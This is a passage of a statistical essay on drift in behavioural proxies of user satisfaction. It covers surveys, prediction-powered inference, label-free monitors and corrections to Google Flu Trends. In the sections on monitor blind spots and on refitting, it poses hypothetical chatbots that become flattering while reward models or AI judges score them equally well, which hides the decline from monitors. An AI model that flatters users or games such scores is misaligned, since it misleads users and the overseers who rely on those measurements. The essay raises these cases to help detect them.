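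In the copying example, about 60 replies are usually enough to tell whether satisfaction is still 60% or has fallen to 42%. In the case where the answers get worse while copying gets easier, the copying rate doesn't change, but 190 replies would probably be enough to show that satisfaction has dropped to 50%.

The log records which satisfied respondents copied their answer, so the survey can also directly measure satisfied users' propensity to copy. This tests for drift itself rather than for a change in satisfaction. Distinguishing a propensity of 0.35 from 0.5 takes about 85 satisfied respondents, or about 140 replies if 60% of users are satisfied.

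All of these numbers are for random samples, and the people who reply to surveys are rarely a random sample. If 60% of users are satisfied, but only 10% of satisfied users reply compared with 20% of dissatisfied ones, just 43% of the replies will come from satisfied users. Sending more invitations won't change that. As long as the two reply rates stay the same, the survey still shows the direction of a change. For example, a fall in satisfaction to 50% would lower the measured figure to 33%. But if a friendlier invitation raises the satisfied users' reply rate to 20%, the reference itself drifts, and the measured figure rises from 43% to 60% even though nobody's opinion has changed.

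A developer can calculate how much nonresponse could distort a satisfaction survey. If 80% of the people asked reply and 60% of them are satisfied, true satisfaction lies between 48% and 68%, depending on whether none or all of the others are satisfied. If only 10% reply, with the same 60% satisfied, the range is 6% to 96%. Persistent follow-up with 200 people can therefore give a better estimate than a pop-up shown to two million.

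### Combining a few answers with many estimates

A company may have 200 direct answers and a model that can estimate satisfaction for every conversation in the log. *Prediction-powered inference* uses both. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give this estimator for an average:

θ̂ = (average of Ŷ over the people not asked) + (average of Y − Ŷ over the people asked)

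Suppose a model estimates whether people were satisfied with their conversations, and its estimates average 70% over 100,000 conversations. For the 200 people who were asked directly, the estimates average 72%, but only 60% said they were satisfied. The model overestimates satisfaction by 12 percentage points in this group, and subtracting that error from the overall average of 70% gives a combined estimate of 58%.

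*A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) writes the estimator in another form, as the average direct answer minus a correction, here 60 − (72 − 70) = 58%. The model shows that the sample happened to include people slightly easier to please than the rest, and the correction adjusts for this.

The method's estimate is correct on average, however badly the model has drifted, as long as the people asked are a random sample and the model didn't learn from their answers. Drift makes the estimate less precise. If the model is well calibrated and its estimates correlate with the direct answers at 0.7, combining it with the 200 answers gives the same precision as about 390 answers alone. At a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent is only about 220.

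A poor model can even do harm. When the people asked are a small part of the total, the combination beats the direct answers alone only if

Var(Ŷ) < 2 Cov(Y, Ŷ)

If the estimates vary as much as the answers do, the correlation between them has to exceed 0.5. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's estimates by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to maximize precision, so a useless model gets a weight near zero. The weight must also be estimated from the data, so very small samples remain a problem. Song and colleagues cite a proof that, for normally distributed data with n answers, PPI++ helps only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 answers and 0.24 for 20.

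The average of Y − Ŷ can also reveal drift. If it was −2 points in spring and is −12 points now, the model overestimates Y by 10 points more than it did. A developer can track the monthly values with a CUSUM, which detects drift even when the traces and the model's outputs look normal. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, for example if the model now overestimates Y for coding and underestimates it for chat, so it helps to check the main kinds of request separately.

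The calculation is invalid if developers train the model on the same answers they use to correct it, because its errors on those answers will be unusually small, which makes the correction too small as well. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show with housing prices that it makes the margins of error too narrow. Developers who have no other training data can split the answers into groups and use each group to correct a model trained on the others.

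Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve the nonresponse problem. If programmers reply a quarter as often as people who chat, a developer can identify the programmers from the log and give each of their replies four times the weight. But if dissatisfied people reply more often than satisfied people with the same recorded features, every method Song and colleagues compared is biased, including the plain average of the direct answers. The model's predictions can't correct this bias, because the developer measures their errors only on people who replied.

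A developer who can ask only a limited number of questions can choose whom to ask. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this approach, called *active inference*. For example, the developer can ask more often where the model's predictions are uncertain, then give those answers less weight to make up for their larger number. With drift, the model may make wrong predictions with high confidence. Every kind of conversation therefore needs some chance of a question, including those where the model's confidence is high.

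### Comparing traces with each other

A developer who has no direct answers from users can still compare traces that would fail for different reasons. If copying falls by 30% but users keep as many edits as before, the copy button is a more likely cause than a fall in satisfaction, which should have lowered both.

As with searches and doctor visits, the comparison misses anything that changes both traces in the same way. Moving a button doesn't affect whether code stays in a file, but a switch from people to automated agents could change both traces. Two traces can also diverge because satisfaction has changed for one group, such as programmers, so a developer should compare them within the same group where possible.

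Banks face a similar problem with automated decisions on credit and fraud, because they may learn only months later whether a decision was right. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* lists signals they can watch in the meantime, though each signal misses some kinds of drift.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's scores | A changed mix of good and bad cases | Scores that stay the same while their meaning changes |
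| The model's inputs | New kinds of customers or requests | Whether the change does any harm |
| The model's uncertainty | Cases unlike those in training | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between models | Drift that affects the models differently | Drift that misleads all of them in the same way |
| Rejections and manual reviews | Sudden changes in operation | Slow drift within the usual range |
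| Labels from another model | Errors that the second model doesn't share | Drift in the second model |

With enough data, a monitor of inputs will also detect changes that don't matter. The same study cites work by Eck and colleagues on supply-chain models, in which every test for a changed distribution was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method intended to raise an alarm only for harmful changes. D3M trains a model whose last layer is a probability distribution rather than a fixed set of numbers. Drawing from this distribution gives many variants that all fit the training data. On familiar data that the model hasn't trained on, the program records the largest gap between any variant's predictions and the average prediction. It repeats this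 many times to find the normal range. If the gap on new data is larger than, say, 90% of the normal values, it raises an alarm. The idea is that the variants will differ most on cases where the training data supports more than one prediction, which is also where the model is likely to be wrong.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets on which models were known to do worse. With batches of 50 new cases, it detected the decline 69% of the time for heart disease records from different hospitals, 74% for everyday photographs and 99% for images of lymph nodes. With batches of ten, the rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart disease results varied widely between repetitions. D3M raised few false alarms on hospital records from 2018 onward, on which a model that predicts patients' deaths had lost little accuracy.

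D3M can therefore detect many changes in the inputs, though its guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of change. The disagreement between its variants depends only on the inputs, so if people start to want something different but the requests and answers stay the same, the variants disagree just as much as before. Reward models that all learned to treat copying as approval would also still agree with each other after the copy button moved.

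### Changes that no monitor of behavior can detect

If two situations produce the same records, no alarm based on those records can distinguish them. In the copying example, answers got worse while copying got easier, and the rate stayed at 30%. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore have only a 5% chance of detecting that drop in satisfaction, whatever rule it used and however much data was logged.

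A popular family of monitors called *conformal test martingales* has a similar limit. Such a monitor scores how typical each new case looks, ranks that score among the earlier ones, and places imaginary bets that the ranks won't be evenly spread. If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average, so large winnings are evidence of a change. Recent work proves that if the cases are independent and a shift leaves the distribution of the scores the same, no monitor based on that score can detect it.

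A monitor can miss a large shift. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) simulated pairs of numbers x and y, where y is on average half of x, and used a score that measured how well y fitted x. When the averages moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the monitor's winnings passed 10²⁵⁵. When they moved to (20, 10), the old and new points formed separate clouds, but the monitor raised no alarm because y was still half of x on average. Missing this shift did no harm, since predictions of y from x stayed as accurate as before.

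Drift that a monitor misses can be harmful. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) trained a program to recognize handwritten digits and monitored its confidence in its best guess, then replaced every digit with a handwritten letter that produced nearly the same confidence. The monitor behaved just as it had with digits, though the program could no longer give a right answer. Letters chosen without regard to confidence set off the alarm quickly.

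A developer who watches the distribution of a reward model's scores has the same problem. If a chatbot replaces helpful answers with flattering ones that score equally well, the distribution doesn't change. Hallberg Szabadváry shows that the best possible score for detecting one particular shift leaves no part of that shift hidden, but designing it requires knowing the shift in advance. He suggests combining several scores, which reduces what can go undetected but doesn't eliminate it. More scores don't help when the data lacks the necessary information. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) concludes that detecting a pure change in how inputs relate to outcomes requires new data with known outcomes.

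### Experiments and records

A company that runs the product can test for drift with an experiment, because it controls which users see which button. If some randomly chosen users keep the old copy button, the ratio of the two groups' copying rates estimates how much the new button changed satisfied users' propensity to copy. This assumes that only satisfied users copy and that the button itself doesn't affect satisfaction. Detecting a fall in the copying rate from 30% to 21% takes about 370 users in each group if each contributes one answer.

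Small changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall in copying from 30% to 29% takes about 33,000 users per group, and a company may not bother to test for it. But ten changes that each reduce copying by the same proportion would bring it down to 21.4%. A company can detect this combined drop by keeping a small random group on the old interface for a year. The comparison measures the combined effect of the company's own changes on copying, but it misses outside events that affect both groups equally.

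A dated log of product changes takes little effort to keep and helps explain a sudden break, but it is weak evidence on its own. Google counted 86 search changes in June and July 2012, about 1.4 a day, so almost any break in the flu series would have coincided with one of them. The log becomes much more useful if the company releases changes at different times in different places. If a change reaches Canada three weeks before Brazil, and copying drops in each country on the day of its release, the change is very probably the cause. The log should therefore record who received each change as well as when.

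To detect drift that training causes, a company can give some users a model that developers haven't trained to increase the trace. Suppose users copy 36% of answers in the main group and 30% in this held-out group. Training has changed something, but the copy rates don't show whether people like the answers more or only copy them more. The company can find out by surveying both groups. If 60% are satisfied in each, training has raised the propensity from 0.5 to 0.6 without raising satisfaction. The comparison gets harder to interpret as the held-out model ages, because the main group may also have benefited from newer knowledge or faster hardware. The company should therefore give both groups those improvements and withhold only the training on the trace from the held-out group.

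Companies can hold out a trace in the same way, by recording it but never using it as a reward. Cursor's count of how often its model made edits served as a held-out trace when the model learned to avoid risky edits. Once developers start rewarding the held-out trace too, they need to hold out a different one.

### Methods that treat changed behavior as changed preference

Many recent recommendation systems and personal assistants are designed to track changes in users' tastes by detecting behavior or feedback that no longer fits their predictions and revising their model of the user. This is the right response when the user's preferences have changed, but not when only the link between preferences and behavior has changed.

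*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that chooses which of several language models' answers to show a user. It predicts the user's rating of each answer and keeps a running average of its errors, in which the newest error counts for 70%. When an error is larger than that average, the system raises its uncertainty about the features of the answer that caused the error and tries more alternatives. It keeps its other conclusions about the user, since someone who starts to prefer longer answers probably still wants accurate ones.

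The main test used ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models. To simulate a change of taste, the researchers reversed some users' ratings, so that the best answer became the worst. With half of the users' ratings reversed, PEARL earned an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that kept learning but didn't explore earned 0.601, and one that stopped learning earned 0.541, about the same as choosing at random. This is good evidence that PEARL recovers quickly when preferences reverse. But in this test, feedback changed only when preferences did. If a redesigned page led people to give lower ratings to answers they liked as much as before, the errors would grow in the same way, and PEARL would start to unlearn preferences that hadn't changed.

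*Personal agents* are assistants that run on a user's own computer and carry out tasks with outside tools. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) have such an agent learn a user's preferences, such as which of six coffee services the user prefers. In their simulation, the agent gets a reward of 1 when its choice matches one drawn from the user's hidden preferences, and 0 otherwise. To test drift, they draw new preferences partway through, so the feedback always reflects the user's preferences correctly, even after the change. Their basic assumption is that the agent's statistics converge on the true preferences, which they acknowledge can fail when feedback is noisy or preferences drift. They prove that the agent can still improve on the language model alone if the remaining error is small enough. A user who accepts the wrong coffee because canceling is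 a nuisance would add to that error, and the agent could not measure by how much.

*PaperFlow* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) responds more slowly to sudden changes. It recommends 20 new scientific papers a day, treats selections as strong evidence about a user's interests and skips as weak evidence, and limits how far any topic's weight can move in one day. It declares a shift in interests only after several days of consistent behavior. This keeps it from mistaking an afternoon spent on a colleague's topic for a new interest, but doesn't protect against a lasting change in the link between selections and interests, as when a researcher starts selecting papers for a student's project.

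The test used 24 simulated researchers, some with planned changes of interest, over 50 days. It scored each list of recommendations against hidden labels of each paper's relevance and, separately, against the papers the simulated researcher selected. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full system scored 0.507 for relevance and 0.709 for selections. A version whose profile of the researcher never changed scored 0.535 and 0.696. Adapting to behavior therefore brought the recommendations slightly closer to what the simulated researchers chose and slightly further from what the labels marked as relevant. The study's explanation is that the labels were stable. A simulation can't show whether the selections or the labels come closer to what a user wants, so it can't determine which version is better.

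In a pilot, five graduate students used the system for five to seven rounds. They chose to read 71% of its top five recommendations and rated their satisfaction at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 58% and 3.5 for a fixed profile. The ratings provide a rough reference for detecting drift, but the pilot was too short to show what happens when a student's interests or habits change.

Drift is also hard to detect in data from real users because their behavior can vary a lot while their preferences stay the same. In *MEMOIR*, Bae (2026) studied about 99,000 people's Amazon reviews of electronics, clothing, shoes and jewelry. The mix of categories that a person reviewed differed from one month to the next by 0.795 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Bae takes this as a sign that preferences change almost everywhere. But if someone always liked five kinds of product equally and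 reviewed one item a month, two successive months would match only a fifth of the time, for an average difference of 0.8. Sparse data alone could therefore produce nearly the whole figure. In Bae's tests, removing the division into months lowered the main accuracy score only from 0.0643 to 0.0633.

*SPRInG* (2026), which presents a method for adapting language models to individual users, compares changes in each user's behavior over time with the random variation in that behavior. It finds changes that exceed this variation and grow over time, so noise can't fully explain them. The comparison doesn't distinguish a new preference from a new habit, task or page layout, which can also have lasting effects.

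A fairer test of any of these systems would include simulated users whose preferences stay fixed while their propensities change. For example, half of the satisfied users could stop leaving feedback one day, and the researchers could count how many of them the system reclassified as dissatisfied. In a working product, the system could ask a few users a direct question before revising its model of them. About 190 replies are enough to detect a ten-point fall in satisfaction, so a company could use that many to check whether a large number of such revisions reflected a real change in what its users wanted.

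## Correcting a measurement that has drifted

By the time Google closed its flu service in 2015, many people saw it as a symbol of big data's hubris. Kandula and Shaman consider this unfair. Google's estimates were a poor substitute for the CDC's figures, but they contained information the CDC's lacked, and researchers found several ways to extract it.

Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimate with older CDC figures, the time of year and Google's own recent errors. The combined model's mean absolute error was 0.232, compared with 0.311 without Google's data and 0.486 for Google's model alone. Adding Google's estimate therefore reduced the error by about a quarter, even though that estimate was less accurate on its own than the model it was added to.

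Averaging explains part of the gain. If two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, the best weight for Google's estimate is

w = (1/0.486²) / (1/0.486² + 1/0.311²) ≈ 0.29

and the weighted average has an error of about 0.26. The combined model did better than that because each week's error in Google's estimates helped to predict the next, so the model could subtract part of it in advance.

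This requires frequent *recalibration*, which means refitting the link against a recent reference. Google did this at most once a year.

### A correction with one number

*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* gives a correction that anyone could do on paper:

this week's ILI = last week's CDC figure × (1 + c × relative change in Google's estimate)

The formula uses only how fast Google's estimates rise or fall, so if they are twice as high as they should be in both weeks, the factor of two cancels out. The best value of c for 2010–13 was 0.65.

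In the week of January 6, 2013, Google's estimate rose from 8.62% to 10.11%, an increase of 17%. The formula turns this into an increase of 11% and raises CDC's previous figure, 4.65%, to about 5.2%. CDC's figure for the week was 4.33%, so the corrected estimate was 0.8 points too high instead of 5.8. (In real time, a forecaster would have had only CDC's provisional figure for the previous week.)

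Over the three seasons, the correction reduced the sum of squared errors from 177.4 to 12.1. Repeating the CDC's last figure gave 17.0. Data from before the 2012–13 season would have produced nearly the same c, 0.66, so Google could have prevented most of that winter's error. But after Google updated its model in 2013, the best value of c rose to 1.1, so c has to be re-estimated when the link changes.

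### Kandula and Shaman's reappraisal

Most earlier studies compared Google's estimates with CDC's final figures, which nobody had when decisions were due. Kandula and Shaman used the same reference, but they also measured the error in CDC's first, partial figures. Outside the 2012–13 season, Google's mean squared error was 0.364, about 2.5 times the partial figures' 0.143. The two errors were almost equal in the region that includes California, where the partial figures were also poor. In 2012–13, Google's error was 33 times that of the partial figures. However, Google's estimates arrived about a week earlier.

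The researchers then corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, separately for the country and for each of ten regions:

1. For the current week, they took seven numbers: CDC's figures for the previous three weeks, and Google's estimates for those weeks and the current one. They used logarithms of all seven.
2. They assembled the same seven numbers for each earlier week in the data, which began in October 2009, together with the CDC figure that the forest should have predicted.
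3. The program built many decision trees, each from a random sample of those weeks. A tree divides the weeks by yes-or-no questions, such as whether Google's current estimate is above 5%, until each group contains weeks with similar CDC figures.
4. The program put the current week through every tree. Each tree placed it in a group of similar past weeks and returned the average of their CDC figures, and the forest averaged the answers of all the trees.
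5. When CDC published another figure, the researchers added it to the data and built a new forest.

Such a forest can learn that when Google's estimate is far above CDC's recent figures, the next CDC figure usually isn't far above them. It also can't return a value higher than any it was trained on. National ILI peaked at 7.7% in the autumn of 2009, so the forest could not have repeated Google's January 2013 estimate of 10.56%. For the same reason, it would underestimate an epidemic worse than any in its training data.

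The correction reduced Google's squared error by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215, across the four seasons other than 2012–13. For 2012–13, the paper's detailed results show the error falling from 5.753 to 0.617, a reduction of 89%, but its abstract reports 80%. The corrected estimates for that season were still less accurate than a forecast from CDC data alone, which had an error of 0.431.

Kandula and Shaman also write that the corrected estimates were more accurate than CDC's partial figures, which seems too generous. The error they give for CDC, 0.301, closely matches their results for one-week-ahead forecasts made from CDC data. The partial figures had an error of about 0.14 in the same seasons. The corrected estimates were therefore more accurate than the estimates that could be made from CDC data at the time, but not more accurate than the partial figure CDC published a week later.

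Adding the corrected estimates also improved forecasts of flu one to four weeks ahead. Squared error fell by a fifth overall, from 0.761 to 0.605, and it fell in all but two regions. Adding the uncorrected estimates left the error about the same when the researchers excluded 2012–13 and increased it when they included that period.

### Repeating last week's figure

A much simpler method also beats Google's model. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) tested the *recency heuristic*, which predicts that this week's ILI percentage will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. With the CDC's first figures instead of its final ones, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

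The heuristic has no parameters to fit, so it can't overfit, and a news scare doesn't affect it unless the scare also sends people to the doctor. It also recovers quickly when the average level of a series shifts and the forecaster doesn't notice. In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite an analysis by the economist Jennifer Castle in which the heuristic has no expected bias one period after such a shift, while the model that was best before the shift is still biased.

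In her *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Castle doubts that simplicity deserves the credit and asks whether adaptability does instead. If so, a complex model refitted every week might do as well or better.

In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) built such a model. Google had added its queries together, but ARGO gives each query its own weight and also uses past CDC figures. Every week, it refits the weights to the previous two years of data, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. Of 100 candidate queries, it used 14 in an average week. The table gives each method's mean absolute error divided by that of the recency heuristic, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than the heuristic's.

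| Method | March 2009 – July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's CDC figure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google Flu Trends alone | 1.83 | 0.78 | 5.03 |
| Last three CDC figures | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Last three CDC figures and Google Flu Trends | 0.89 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

ARGO's error was 35% lower than the heuristic's, while the error of the model with three CDC figures and no searches was only 7% lower. Searches may not explain the whole difference, because ARGO also uses CDC figures from earlier seasons. But searches do give early notice that flu has started to rise or fall faster, which last week's figure can't. Week-to-week changes in ARGO's estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with changes in CDC's figures, compared with 0.44 for the heuristic.

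Refitting also let ARGO correct its errors. It underestimated flu in the first week of the 2009 outbreak, then shifted weight from past CDC figures to searches and corrected the error the next week. In 2012–13 it still mistimed the peak by one week, compared with about four for Google's model.

How much history to use in each refit is a compromise, because a short window drops an outdated link between searches and flu quickly but gives noisy estimates. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, found that adding Google's estimates to CDC data reduced the average error by 52.7% with a four-week window and by 16.0% with a 32-week window. The reduction was larger with the four-week window mainly because four weeks of CDC data alone make a poor model. With Google's estimates included, the longer window was more accurate, with a median error of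 0.067 compared with 0.082 for the shorter one.

The benefit isn't guaranteed. In *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, adding Google's estimates to a model based on the CDC's first figures left the average error at 0.20 in 2011–12, raised it from 0.30 to 0.45 in 2012–13, and lowered it from 0.32 to 0.28 in 2013–14. The model used Google's estimate as a single number, so it couldn't give less weight to only the queries that had become unreliable.

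*Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* (Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky, 2019) added nowcasts from Google searches to one of the best forecasting models available, which had used no internet data. The nowcasts raised the model's score from 0.368 to 0.402 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perfect knowledge of the current week would have raised it to 0.442, so the nowcasts achieved nearly half of the possible gain. But the nowcasts made short-term forecasts worse in December and early January, when flu tends to rise fastest and an early estimate would be most useful.

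### Cleaning the search data

Researchers outside Google now also have to deal with the declining quality of Google Trends data. For *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) downloaded data on the same 161 flu-related terms several times in early 2024. On February 11, 64% of the values were zeros. Two weeks later, 84% were, probably because Google had changed its algorithm.

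Researchers have repaired Google search data in three steps. First, they group rare queries that rise and fall together and ask Google for the combined volume, which is more likely to exceed the privacy threshold below which Google reports zero. In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had 96%, 63% and 86% zeros separately, but 40% when combined. Second, they smooth out sampling noise with curves fitted only to past data, since a forecaster wouldn't have later data. Third, they remove long-term trends, which may reflect changes in Google's service or in people's vocabulary.

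The researchers then forecast flu hospitalizations one week ahead from October 2022 to April 2024. Compared with a model that used no searches, adding raw Google Trends data increased the squared error by 54% nationally and 22% across the states. Adding cleaned data reduced it by 58% nationally and 24% across the states. The state result is well supported, but the national one is based on 80 weeks, and the improvement was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

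Cleaning can remove noise from search data, but it can't reveal that sick people have begun to search less. Djorno and colleagues account for that change separately, by refitting their forecasting model every week to the latest two years of hospital data.

### A reference that keeps arriving

All of these methods need new official figures. The recency heuristic uses only those figures, and the others use them to set how much weight to give the search data. Distortions in the official figures, such as those caused by changes in how readily sick people see a doctor, also carry over into the methods' estimates.

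CDC's official flu figures can be interrupted. CDC stopped publishing its weekly flu report during the government shutdown of October 2013 (CIDRAP, *Suspension of CDC flu tracking raises concern*, 2013), and it stopped releasing its data again when another shutdown began in October 2025 (WTOP, *CDC data blackout during shutdown raising flu season concerns*, 2025). The second time, the flu report did not return until mid-November (Axios, *Health data staggers back post-shutdown*, 2025). CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for the week ending November 7, 2026 came out on schedule six days later and describes all its data as preliminary.

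People rely most on search data when official figures are missing, which is also when nobody can check whether searches still track illness. During the 2025 gap in official data, *The shutdown's impact on health* (Angry Bear, 2025) relied on a Yale dashboard that combined several sources, including medical records and Google Trends. A correction learned before such a gap stays usable for a while but becomes less reliable every week. Forecasting from old CDC data alone doesn't solve the problem, because those forecasts also get worse with time. In Kandula and Shaman's tests, their squared error rose from 0.327 one week ahead to 1.199 four weeks ahead.

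### How refitting can hide drift

A company that infers preferences can usually find something to refit its model to, such as thumbs-up ratings or an AI judge's verdicts. But this reference may be *contaminated*, meaning that changes to the product can distort it. Suppose the reference is m = s + b, where s is true satisfaction and b is the contamination. Refitting makes the model's estimate equal to m, so the measured error is zero even though the estimate differs from true satisfaction by b.

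Suppose a company estimates user satisfaction from the share of users who copy its chatbot's answers, and every month refits the relationship between the two to an AI judge's verdicts. At first, 60% of users are satisfied and half of them copy, so the copying rate is 30%. Over the next year, training makes the chatbot more flattering. Satisfaction falls by one percentage point a month to 48%, and copying falls to 24%, but the judge rates flattering answers highly, so its satisfaction estimate stays at 60%.

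With the original link, the model would now estimate 48%, and the 12-point disagreement with the judge would prompt someone to investigate. Monthly refitting keeps that disagreement from building up. Each month the model and the judge differ by only about one point, and the program closes the gap by lowering its estimate of the propensity, which drifts from 0.50 to 0.40. The copying rate correctly indicated a problem, but refitting removed that signal from the model's estimates.

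A company can guard against this by keeping an old version of the model running and recording the fitted values over time. In the flu case, the change in c from 0.65 to 1.1 was a clear sign that the relation between Google's estimates and CDC's had changed. In the copying example, a propensity that falls every month is a similar sign. It doesn't show whether the copying or the judge has changed, so the company would still have to ask some users.

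### When there is no reference

If a company has no trustworthy reference, it can't correct the link, but it can limit the harm that a wrong estimate does.

One option is to report wider uncertainty. Suppose a survey finds that satisfied users copy half the time, and the company assumes that this probability could change by up to 0.05 per quarter. At a copying rate of 30%, satisfaction lies between 55% and 67% after one quarter. After a year without another survey, the range is 43% to 100%. Such a range quickly becomes too wide to tell a good model from a bad one, and the assumed speed of drift is itself a guess. Katsikopoulos and colleagues want ranges that come from evidence rather than from convenient assumptions. A flu forecaster can calculate them from past errors, but this is impossible without a reference to measure the errors against.

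The company can also give the trace less weight. Suppose the last survey found 60% satisfaction, with a standard error of 5 points after allowing for the survey's age, and the estimate from copying is now 42%, with a standard error of 10 points. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives the trace a weight of 0.2 and a combined estimate of 56.4%. If the copy button caused the fall, this avoids most of the mistake. But if satisfaction really has dropped by 18 points, the company sees a drop of less than 4 and reacts too late. Meta accepted a similar trade-off when it used predicted user signals only to help select training examples.

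When a system acts for one person, it can ask before doing anything consequential. If it believes with probability P that it has understood what the person wants, a mistake would cost L, and a question costs k, it should ask when

(1 − P) × L > k

Suppose an assistant is 95% sure what the user wants, and answering a question takes the user half a minute. If ordering the wrong coffee would waste five minutes, the expected loss is a quarter of a minute, so the assistant should order without asking. If canceling the wrong flight would waste the equivalent of ten hours, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so it should ask. To cancel without asking, it would need to be more than 99.9% sure, and an unchecked trace can hardly justify that much confidence. Drift makes P unreliable, so the size of the possible loss is a safer guide than the system's confidence.

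Questions take time and can defeat the purpose of an assistant. People who get too many may start approving everything without reading it, which makes their approvals another trace with an uncertain meaning. The system also gets answers only when it chooses to ask, so they are little help in judging the small decisions it makes on its own.

The last option is to retire the signal, as Google did. This is the right choice if the link may have reversed, as when a long reading time comes to mean confusion instead of interest. In other cases it can waste a lot of information. Removing Google's estimates from Lazer and colleagues' combined model would have raised its error by a third. Researchers could calculate that loss because they had the CDC's figures, but a company without a reference can't tell how much information it would lose. It would also learn less about users who never answer questions,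 since their behavior is its only evidence of what they prefer. The company can keep recording the trace without acting on it, so a later survey can show whether it has become useful again.
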